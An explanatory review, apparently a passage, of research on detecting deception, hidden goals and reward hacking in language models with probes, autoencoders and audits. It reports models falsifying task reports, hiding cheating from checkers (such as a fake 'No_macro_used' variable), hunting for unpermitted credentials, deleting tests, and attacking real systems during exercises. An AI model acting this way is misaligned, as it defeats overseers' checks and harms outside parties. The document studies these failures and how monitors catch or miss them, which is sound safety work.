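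The new probe does best by a wide margin. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are partly expected, because its training data separated truth from both compliance and likelihood. The score of 0.976 is better evidence, but there may be other confounders. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when the replies shared a persona prompt.

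None of these scores can also distinguish a detector of lies from a detector of false statements, because the researchers kept only questions that the default assistant answers correctly. On those questions, what the assistant believes always matches the truth. Telling the two detectors apart requires questions on which the model is sincerely mistaken. A lie detector should not fire when the model repeats its mistake, but should fire when the model gives the correct answer while believing it to be wrong.

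### Lies that a model has learned

In most of these tests, a prompt tells the model to lie or gives it a character to play. Cooney and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors also work on lies that models learned in training. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something and deny it when asked. One set acts as if the user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, these models use the feminine form of the verb, but they deny knowing the user's gender if the user asks.

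The researchers needed evidence that these models believed what they were hiding. They discarded responses whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and checked whether the belief affected the models' behavior on unfamiliar tasks. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other.

Here is how well four detectors did on prompted lies and on these trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.50:

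| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Another model reading the written reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The model that read the reasoning had an advantage, because the researchers had selected lies that showed up there. Goldowsky-Dill's probe was also near chance when a prompt produced the gender secret, so it seems to miss this kind of lie whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

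In tests on 31 models, all four detectors worked better on the more capable ones. The tests covered only lies that models were prompted to tell, so they don't show whether the trend holds for lies that models were trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Deception features in a game

Sparse autoencoder features might avoid some of these problems, since nobody has to choose examples of deception before training the autoencoder. *The Secret Agenda*, which found "deception" features inactive during lies, also tried to use them to control lying. Each model received the transcript of a social game in which it secretly led one team. The other players demanded to know which team it was on, and telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played as few as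 two games.

Of the GemmaScope features expected to fire, only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", did so reliably. The researchers then searched a set of features for Llama 3.3 70B and adjusted more than 100 with labels related to deception. None of them stopped the model from lying, even at its lowest setting. The steering tool worked, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

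The steering result is weaker evidence against the labels than the features' failure to activate, because another feature could have compensated for the one that was turned down. These lies may also not be the kind that matters most for safety, since everyone in such a game expects bluffing and the model may have treated the whole transcript as fiction.

A second experiment used 149 prompts that tempted the model to trade on inside information. This time, unlabelled features clearly separated replies that made the trade from replies that refused. But a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it, and some of the most useful features were labelled "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". The separation may therefore reflect the topic of the reply and the action taken rather than deception.

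### Why good examples are scarce

Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is a lack of examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. They give three reasons why apparent examples may be something else.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but the model probably isn't trying to mislead her.

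A model that says something false may be playing a part. In one MASK scenario, the model is an agent guarding secret documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. In another test, the user says that a correct answer will help them build a weapon and asks for a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive the user.

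Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere, but the claim would be labeled a lie in a dataset based on Gemini's beliefs in another conversation.

They consider five ways round the problem:

| Proposal | What remains difficult |
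|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent | Someone still has to establish the belief, and role-play is still ambiguous |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model doesn't write down counts as honesty |
| Fine-tune a belief or a lie into the model | The result may be a reflex, and the belief needs checking like any other |
| Study deception that arises without prompting | There are more rival explanations for each case |
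| Train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises | Nobody can test this without the missing examples |

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that a detector works on strategic deception, and the disagreements over what counts as a lie in role-play support this. They don't claim that detectors fail on it, and one of the probes above might already work. Combining the proposals helps, as when Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned a belief into a model, checked for it in the model's reasoning and tested it on new tasks, but even this selects for lies that somebody already knows how to detect.

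Agents that use tools may provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words.

### From a high AUROC to a false alarm

Zhang and colleagues had nine models carry out everyday tasks with simulated email, shopping and music apps, under pressures such as a conflicting instruction or a broken file. A judge model then compared each agent's report to the user with the record of what the agent had seen and done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted no emails because it had used up its quota, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The judge labels such cases "falsification", which means that the report contradicts the record, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

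Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to detect these reports. The probes read the activations of a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcript, not those of the agent that wrote the report. They therefore can't be detecting the agent's beliefs or intentions, and may be picking up GLM's response to a visible contradiction.

The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. That sounds nearly perfect, but AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and anyone who uses a detector has to pick one:

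| False-positive rate on neutral turns | Deceptive runs detected |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

With only 37 deceptive runs, these percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the middle one is about 41% to 71%.

The two columns also count different things. The false-positive rate is per *turn*, while detection is per *run*, and a run averages 16 turns. If each turn independently had a 2% chance of a false alarm, about 28% of honest runs would have at least one. The AUROC shows that it can't be that bad here, assuming that it compares whole runs. An AUROC of 0.979 means that an honest run outscores a deceptive one in 2.1% of pairs. At the 2% threshold, the probe misses 16 deceptive runs, and any honest run that it flags must outscore all 16. The share of honest runs flagged is therefore at most

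$$\frac{0.021}{16/37} \approx 4.9\%$$

The true figure could be above or below 2%, so nobody should read the table as giving a false-positive rate for runs.

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 57% of deceptive cases and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, counting both in the same way. Suppose also that one case in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 cases, we would expect:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
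|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 57 | 1,998 | 2,055 |
| No alarm | 43 | 97,902 | 97,945 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 57 of the 2,055 alarms are correct, or about 3%. If deception were as common as in the test set, where 37 of 332 runs were deceptive, about 78% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. About 2% of alarms would be correct if the detector flagged 19% of deceptive cases and 1% of honest ones, or if it flagged 100% of deceptive cases and 5% of honest ones. For half of the alarms to be correct when it detects 57% of deceptive cases, it could flag only about one in 1,750 honest cases.

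Showing that a detector is this good would take a much larger test. Even if the detector raised no false alarms, researchers would need about 5,250 honest cases to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was low enough. The labels would have to be just as reliable, because a perfect detector would appear to fail the test if more than one in 1,750 of the cases labeled honest were really deceptive.

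## What would show that a model has a goal or an intention?

Deception needs a purpose, and researchers who test deception detectors usually give the model one through a prompt or fine-tuning. Showing that a model has a purpose of its own is harder. Here, a goal is an outcome that a model acts to bring about, and an intention is a course of action it has chosen to reach that outcome. Neither definition requires consciousness.

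### From a topic to a goal

Suppose a feature fires on biographies of dictators, election reports and advice about office politics. "Texts about power" would be a good label. But the feature would also fire when someone asks for a summary of Roman history, so its firing is no evidence that the model wants power. A state that works as the model's own goal should do more. Take the seller from the earlier examples, and a unit that someone has labelled "make the sale":

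| What a goal should do | Test | Result if the unit only encodes the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Persist across contexts | Read the unit while the customer chats about the weather | It goes quiet when nobody mentions selling |
| Select means | Change which tactic works on the customer, with and without the unit | Ablating the unit doesn't affect the choice of tactic |
| Respond to obstacles | Withdraw the discount halfway through the chat | The unit has no bearing on whether the seller finds another route |
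| Redirect behaviour when changed | Patch in the state of a seller who wants the customer to cancel | The seller talks about cancelling but keeps selling |

Persistence alone is weak evidence, because a unit that encodes "this chat is in French" would persist too. Redirection is the most demanding test, and it needs the same controls as any other patching or steering experiment. A model could behave as if it had a goal without any single unit encoding it, and then every unit tested might fail all four tests.

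### A plan in a puzzle game

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network has no built-in simulator of the game, but it plays better when given extra time before moving. The improvement could come from planning or from learned rules of thumb.

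The team guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either could be "never". Each layer's activations have the same 8-by-8 layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square, and a linear probe predicted the two facts from those numbers.

The probes did far better than similar probes applied to the board itself. The board probes are a weak baseline, because a probe given only one square can't locate the boxes, while the network has already combined information from many squares. So far, the result shows only that the network encodes a prediction of the player's moves.

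Bush and colleagues then made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The forecast they read from the network became more accurate over those rounds. In some levels, it changed from a direct route to a longer one when the direct route was impossible, and the network also adapted when walls appeared or disappeared. These examples are hand-picked, but they are the kind of evidence the obstacle test requires.

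To test redirection, they built levels with a short and a long route to the same end. The player normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, added the direction for the first step of the long route, and left the rest to the network. An edit succeeded only if the player solved the level by the long route:

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
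|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Player's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often on the player's route in layer 3. The five random edits had an average success rate of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Since no rate can be below zero, at least one of the five must have worked more than 60% of the time. Disturbing the short route is evidently sometimes enough to send the player the other way. The box's route in layer 3 is better evidence, because random edits there almost never worked.

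These edits changed the route, but the player still delivered every box, so the study is better evidence of an intention, in the narrow sense above, than of a goal. Finding the goal would require locating the state that marks a square as a target, changing it to mark an empty corner instead, and checking whether the player starts pushing boxes there.

The researchers could also list the parts of a plan before they trained a probe, and the network stored those parts square by square. Nobody has a comparable list for the goal of avoiding retraining, which a language model might have.

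### An objective that researchers planted

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tried something closer to that problem. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

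In training, the model first read invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences of reward models, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. It was then trained to act on 47 of them. The other five help test whether the model has a goal or a collection of habits. If it acts on those too, 47 separate habits can't explain its behaviour.

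Auditors had trouble without the training data. In a later study, AI agents could solve the task with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for those documents.

A model trained on documents about the biases of reward models might well have a feature for that topic without having learned to act on the information. The obvious control is a copy of the model that went through only the first stage of training, on those documents. If the feature fires equally in both copies when someone asks for an omelette recipe, it shows what the model learned from the documents. It is much better evidence of an objective if the feature fires only in the fully trained copy.

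An audit's success also depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours that the models don't disclose when asked. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. A goal that nobody planted may have no documents describing it, so success on the document-trained models could overstate how well an audit would find such a goal. Anthropic has also run a blind audit of three models trained to sabotage the company, but they weren't trained to hide the sabotage or evade the audit.

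An audit of an ordinary model is also difficult because there may be nothing to find. Auditors who know that a model has a hidden objective can keep looking until they find it. To estimate how often this kind of search produces a false discovery, researchers need to include untouched models among those they give auditors, without saying which are which.

### Turning activations into English

Anthropic researchers have since developed a tool that needs no list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

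1. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and teaches the reconstructor to bring it closer.

If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average over all inputs, the score is

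$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose an activation encodes only that an engineer is having an affair and that the model faces shutdown. The verbaliser, itself a capable language model, may have learned from its training data that such stories are usually safety tests, and add "this is a safety evaluation". The reconstructor can learn to turn that phrase back into the right activation. The score will then be high even though the original model never represented the scenario as a test.

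The two models could also develop a private code, in which words no longer have their ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so a private code seems unlikely here.

A bigger problem is that the descriptions often make obviously false claims about the input text, and further training did not make these rarer. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than specific ones, and so were claims that recurred over several tokens. But the researchers could establish these differences in reliability only for claims about the text, because there are no known correct answers for checking claims about what the model thinks.

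The verbaliser's initial training may also influence its descriptions. It first learns from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model reading the text "must be thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

One of their experiments comes close to a redirection test. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, rebuilt the activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random direction had a smaller effect.

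This suggests that the model was using information about rewards. It could also mean that "penalty" makes the model more careful to obey the user. Asking the model for any number at all would help separate these explanations, since a model that seeks the reward should still switch from even to odd. The original behaviour was also fragile, and didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

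In the test with a planted objective, AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without any training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found that the autoencoder's output described this as a known bias of reward models. The conversation hadn't mentioned reward models, so the state at least persisted when the topic was something else.

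However, an agent won if it showed that the model *knew* its behaviours were documented biases. This is weaker evidence than showing that the knowledge causes the behaviour, which would require suppressing the knowledge and checking whether the model stops adding chocolate. The choice of layer also mattered. The team used a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, and reward models never came up in the results from autoencoders on a later layer. An auditor who didn't know the answer might have chosen the wrong layer and found nothing.

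### Does the model know that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Anyone can read a suspicion the model writes down, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the model as aware if a grader found that at least one description referred to a test.

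With no way to observe the model's belief directly, they changed things that ought to affect it:

| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | More awareness in tests | Above 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% in coding sessions |
| Steer towards or away from "this is a test" | Awareness rises or falls | As expected in all six evaluations |
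| Rewrite the prompts to look more realistic | Less awareness | Equal or lower in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

Seven of those ten evaluations had no written sign of awareness at all.

The 4% comes from 2 of 50 coding sessions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, and a rate slightly above 5% in an evaluation can't be distinguished from it. The measure is also very sensitive to mistakes, because a transcript counts as aware if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test. If the verbaliser mentioned a test by mistake at one token in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware.

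A more serious problem is that all three results would also appear if the descriptions tracked the *topic* of testing. Exam questions have a recognisable style, which rewriting removes. Steering puts the concept of a test into the activations, where a good verbaliser should detect it whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Some of the descriptions counted as awareness said only that a question resembled a known benchmark. Both coding sessions that raised false alarms were about designing evaluations.

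In one evaluation, a blackmail scenario, the model often did write that it suspected a test. The autoencoder detected less awareness there than the text revealed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply. But the suspicion was missing even from descriptions of tokens next to where the model wrote it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, which seems right. A low reading is not evidence that a model thinks the situation is real.

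### Several tools on one model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview combines this kind of verbaliser with sparse autoencoder features and emotion vectors. An emotion vector is a direction derived from stories in which a character feels a particular emotion. In Anthropic's separate study of these vectors, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose a user claimed to have taken became more dangerous.

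In one episode, an early version of the model was told not to look at the answer to a task but saw it by accident. It submitted the number but widened its confidence interval, reasoning in writing that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser described an attempt to cheat while keeping deniability. This is good evidence of an intention to conceal, because the model picked a means that made sense only if someone might become suspicious. But most of that evidence is in the model's words and actions, and the internal readings could be descriptions of the same words.

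In another case, there was no written reasoning to examine. The model used macros in a task that forbade them, then defined an unused variable called No_macro_used and set it to True. The verbaliser described this as a trick to fool an automated checker. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a checker had caused the behaviour.

In a session where the model was searching for credentials it had no permission to use, Anthropic strengthened a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". The model then tended to stop and refuse, which the label alone would not predict, since a stronger drive to take risks should have intensified the search. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then worked by ordinary means. The feature seems to make a dangerous option more noticeable and, when strong enough, to mark it as wrong.

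In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive. Features for rule-breaking can show that a model represents an action as forbidden, but not that it took the action *because* it was forbidden, or that it had any aim beyond finishing the task.

Anthropic ran a causal test of evaluation awareness on an early version of Mythos Preview. Suppressing directions associated with being tested or monitored led to moderately more misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Suppressing directions from random contrasts, such as a train arriving versus a train leaving, had smaller effects or no significant effect. The model therefore seems to use something along the testing and monitoring directions, which might be a belief about being tested or a more general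 caution that the directions also contain.

### Emotions or situations?

Positive emotion vectors such as "peaceful" made Mythos Preview *more* likely to take destructive actions, and negative ones made it stop and think. Yet in other episodes, a "desperation" vector rose as the model repeatedly failed at a task and fell when it found a way to cheat. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, offers two explanations:

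- The vectors track functional emotions, meaning internal states that influence the model much as emotions influence people.
- The model represents its *situation*, such as having few options left or being watched, and the vectors pick up only the part of this that people describe in emotional language.

Peiris favours the second. "Paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" a personality trait, but steering with either made the model more careful. This makes sense if both suggest a situation that calls for caution. Peiris also finds it odd that "satisfied" rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. This point is less persuasive, since people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

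The proposed test applies emotion vectors to the episodes of concealment, for which Anthropic reported only features and verbaliser descriptions. If the emotion vectors do not respond while features for concealment activate, a monitor based on emotions would miss this behaviour. If they do respond, the result would be less informative than Peiris suggests, because the vectors might be picking up a situation that merely resembles an emotional one. To find out, researchers would need to vary the situation while holding the emotion vectors fixed, and then do the reverse.

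A feature that seems to encode a goal may instead encode the model's situation. For example, a "desperation" vector that predicts cheating could encode a drive to succeed at any cost, but it could equally encode "no permitted route has worked". Offering the model an honest way to report failure would help distinguish these explanations, because a model driven to succeed at any cost should ignore the offer.

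### Do three tools make three pieces of evidence?

Agreement between several tools is stronger evidence when the tools don't make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of three tools flags 80% of real cover-ups and 10% of harmless passages about cover-ups, and that 1 in 1,000 of all these passages is a real cover-up. A flag from one tool multiplies the odds of a real cover-up by 8. If the tools' errors are independent, three flags multiply the odds by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, which raises the probability to about 34%. If the tools always flag the same passages, the second and third flags add no evidence, and the probability is only 0.8%.

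The tools in the system card all read activations from the same model on the same text. The verbaliser starts as a version of that model, and Claude models also wrote the stories used to derive the emotion vectors and graded many of the outputs. The tools process activations differently, so a confabulated detail from the verbaliser is unlikely to match a badly divided sparse autoencoder feature. But they could all confuse a topic with a goal at the same time.

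Anthropic's comparison of two methods shows why agreement needs a baseline. A linear probe for evaluation awareness correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's descriptions. The system card presents four transcripts that both methods flagged, with the probe's flags defined as its top 5% of scores. If the verbaliser flagged 7% of turns and the two methods were unrelated, both would still flag about 3.5 turns in every 1,000, so a large collection would be expected to contain a few joint examples by chance.

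Disagreement between methods must count as evidence too. When the model deleted a test file, the verbaliser's output often mentioned a grader, but Anthropic found no sparse autoencoder feature for awareness of one. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suggested that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That may be correct, but if a matching feature confirms a finding and a missing one is attributed to the autoencoder's limitations, the autoencoder can't provide evidence against any finding.

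Researchers can measure the overlap by running every tool on passages where the answer is known to be no, such as novels about fraud or reviews of malicious code, and counting how often all the tools raise a false alarm on the same passage. In the example above, this would happen on 1 in 1,000 harmless passages if the tools were independent, and on 100 in 1,000 if they were fully dependent.

Evidence from outside the activations is usually stronger than another method of interpreting them. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model took the user to be a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples are independent evidence because they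 would exist even if the autoencoder's verbaliser had confabulated.

### Changing the evidence in front of an agent

Anthropic's September 2026 incident assessment relies more on this kind of outside evidence. It concerns four cases in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In July, Anthropic had said that the models apparently thought the targets were simulated, because they wrote this in their reasoning. It now considers that claim too strong to base on the models' own statements.

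In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious software package. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number, briefly tried to get money to pay for one, and eventually found another way to register. This behaviour clearly passes the tests of selecting means and responding to obstacles, and no interpretability tool is needed to see that. It is evidence of the goal given in the instructions, to find a secret on a target machine.

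Anthropic then reran the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Just before the model committed to the plan, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated route instead. The model's statements about the network therefore had little influence on its actions unless the evidence left no room for doubt.

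The internal readings added less evidence. Of 234 actions where the written reasoning described the environment as simulated, 44 (19%) had natural language autoencoder descriptions suggesting it was real. Anthropic calls this weakly suggestive. The network was real, so a description that mentions a real payment page may reflect what was on the page. Repeating the measurement in an actual simulation would show how often the tool wrongly describes a simulated environment as real.

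Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if researchers had shown how often the same methods find a planted goal in an equally capable model.

In the most informative experiment on motives, Anthropic reran a model that had lost contact with its target and gone on to attack outside systems, this time with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty. When restarted from the point where the target disappeared, the model quit within four turns every time. When restarted from a later point, where it was already reasoning about whether the network was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. This pattern fits a model that keeps going because nobody has given it a way to stop, and that becomes harder to stop once it has started. A fixed desire to attack would not explain it well.

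## Does a useful monitor need a correct label?

Anthropic struggled to determine why its models had attacked real systems. A company might still want an alarm for such attacks before anyone can explain them, and a working alarm seems valuable whatever its activations encode. Researchers disagree about how widely this reasoning applies.

### Judging a method by its results

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a real goal, such as catching a model that schemes against its developers. They then choose a proxy task, which is something they can measure on today's models and whose success would convince them they were closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes.

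Much of their case comes from their own work on sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on it and found designs that rebuilt activations more accurately, but they couldn't say how a somewhat smaller error was useful. They learned more from tests on tasks. They had predicted that a probe reading a few interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't.

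Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering direction for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than this simple direction.

The strongest form of the argument is that appealing internal measures can mislead researchers for months, while a well-chosen task exposes the mistake. This leaves room for understanding, since the task can be to uncover a goal that other researchers have planted in a model. Nanda and colleagues also describe how their approach could fail. A lie detector that picks up only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score very well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception.

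### Will it work somewhere else?

Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic test still relies on what it was meant to avoid. A good score on a proxy justifies trust elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would produce the same score but fail where it matters. Nanda and colleagues took the disappointing autoencoder probes as one reason to give autoencoders less priority. Joshi and colleagues think the training data didn't determine which features should carry over, and that a causal account would have made the probes' failure predictable. For instance, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can learn to separate them from that data alone. A researcher who knows this can predict which new texts might break a sentiment probe.

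They ask less of a monitor than of other tools, though. They say that sorting cases into two classes needs only the weakest guarantee they consider. Any mixture of the underlying variables works, as long as a linear boundary still separates the classes. Editing a single piece of knowledge is harder because the researcher has to isolate each variable.

The reply is right about the danger but seems too optimistic about the remedy. Guarantees of this kind depend on assumptions about the data, and checking that those assumptions hold in a new setting may be as hard as testing the monitor there. Testing is more direct where it is possible, so a causal account is most useful where nobody can run the test, as with strategic deception, which has hardly any confirmed examples.

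The Sonnet result also depends partly on whether a label is correct. The rise in misbehaviour from 0% to 8% suggests that the original tests missed something, but 8% is a fair estimate for real use only if the direction encodes awareness of being tested. If it encodes a more general caution, removing it would make the model misbehave more than it does in real use.

### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking is a good test case for this dispute because it often leaves evidence that people can check. A model hacks its reward when it gets a good score in a way its developers didn't want, such as by deleting a test that its code fails.

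Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) hacked in 50 to 96% of attempts on three agent benchmarks. These rates reflect a broad definition of hacking, with examples ranging from copying remembered solutions to reasoning about hidden tests. The team used simple synthetic code examples to find a difference-in-means direction that activates when models hack. It reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by a model that reads the written reasoning.

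The title claims that models "know", but the text describes a signal that "accompanies" reward hacking. To argue that the signal is a real concept, Goodfire shows the internet passages that activate it most. One describes manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another describes a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. This is decent evidence that the signal, which was found using code, isn't just a response to coding style. But both passages describe gaming a measure, and the model isn't gaming one when it reads them. The signal could mean "this is a case of gaming" without the model recognising that it is doing something its developers would object to.

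Researchers could test the claim that the model "knows" by comparing models that cheat deliberately with models that write the same code because they misread the task. If "knows" is accurate, the signal should be stronger in the models that cheat deliberately. Until that is shown, "accompanies" is the better verb. The post appears on a site that advertises Goodfire's product and pricing, so the company has an interest in using "knows".

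In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) independently studied similar probes. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had up to three turns to solve a programming problem. Most prompts permitted shortcuts, because under a neutral prompt the model took them in only 0.9% of runs. GPT-5.4 read the final code and tests and labelled most runs for tampering, hard-coded answers and similar tricks. A simple rule labelled the rest as honest. A human annotator, helped by a language model, audited 305 runs and agreed with 97% of the labels.

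The detectors had to rank cheating runs above honest ones on the same problem, so they couldn't succeed by learning which problems lead to more cheating. On problems absent from training, a probe reading activations had an average AUROC of 0.987. A classifier using only 22 features of the finished files reached 0.985, and combining the two gave 0.997. The probe and the file classifier scored similarly partly because the labels reflect what GPT-5.4 could detect in those files, so a cheat that left no trace in them would count as honest.

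These results don't require the model to represent tampering as breaking a rule. One prompt made passing the tests the only goal, "by any means necessary", so tampering with them followed the instructions. The detectors worked both on that prompt and on prompts without that permission.

The choice of what to mark mattered a great deal. One version of the detector learned from every attempt to cheat, and another learned only from attempts that fooled the visible tests but failed hidden ones. These are their AUROCs on problems where the model could edit the tests:

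| Cheating that the detector learned from | Finding all attempts | Finding successful cheats |
|---|---:|---:|
| All attempts | 0.962 | 0.752 |
| Successful cheats only | 0.303 | 0.987 |

The second detector usually ranks an attempt to cheat below an honest run, because only 333 of the 2,478 attempts in the test data for these problems succeeded, and a detector trained on success learns to treat failed attempts as not cheating. Someone could reasonably label both detectors "reward hacking", but a buyer who relied on that label might miss most attempts. So even a purely practical monitor needs a correct description of the cases it catches, though it doesn't need a correct theory of what the model is thinking.

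Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of combining a probe's evidence across tokens, and the original scores were a poor guide to performance in a new environment. Averaging the eight highest token scores gave 0.987 on the original kind of problem, but 0.634 on a different set of coding tasks that tempt models to cheat. Learning how much attention to give each token gave 0.982 and 0.917. The method that scored slightly higher on the original problems did much worse on the new tasks. Joshi and colleagues worry about this kind of failure, but a test in the new environment revealed it without a causal account.

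In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without any examples of the model's own reward hacking. After further training made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor still detected it. Qu also steered the model with the same representation, which reduced hacking while preserving honest, successful answers. This intervention is better evidence that the representation is related to how the model cheats, though a general tendency to take shortcuts would explain the result just as well as knowledge of wrongdoing would.

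### When the output is not enough

A monitor that reads activations also has to outperform simpler ones. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a very small model learned to exploit a faulty arithmetic grader by copying a wrong answer from its prompt. A linear probe detected this with an AUROC of 0.998, while a control with shuffled labels scored 0.54, so the probe had found a real signal. But a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt was right every time. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe scored only 0.565, which is close to guessing. This was one toy task with single training runs, but every such probe should be compared with a simpler monitor in this way.

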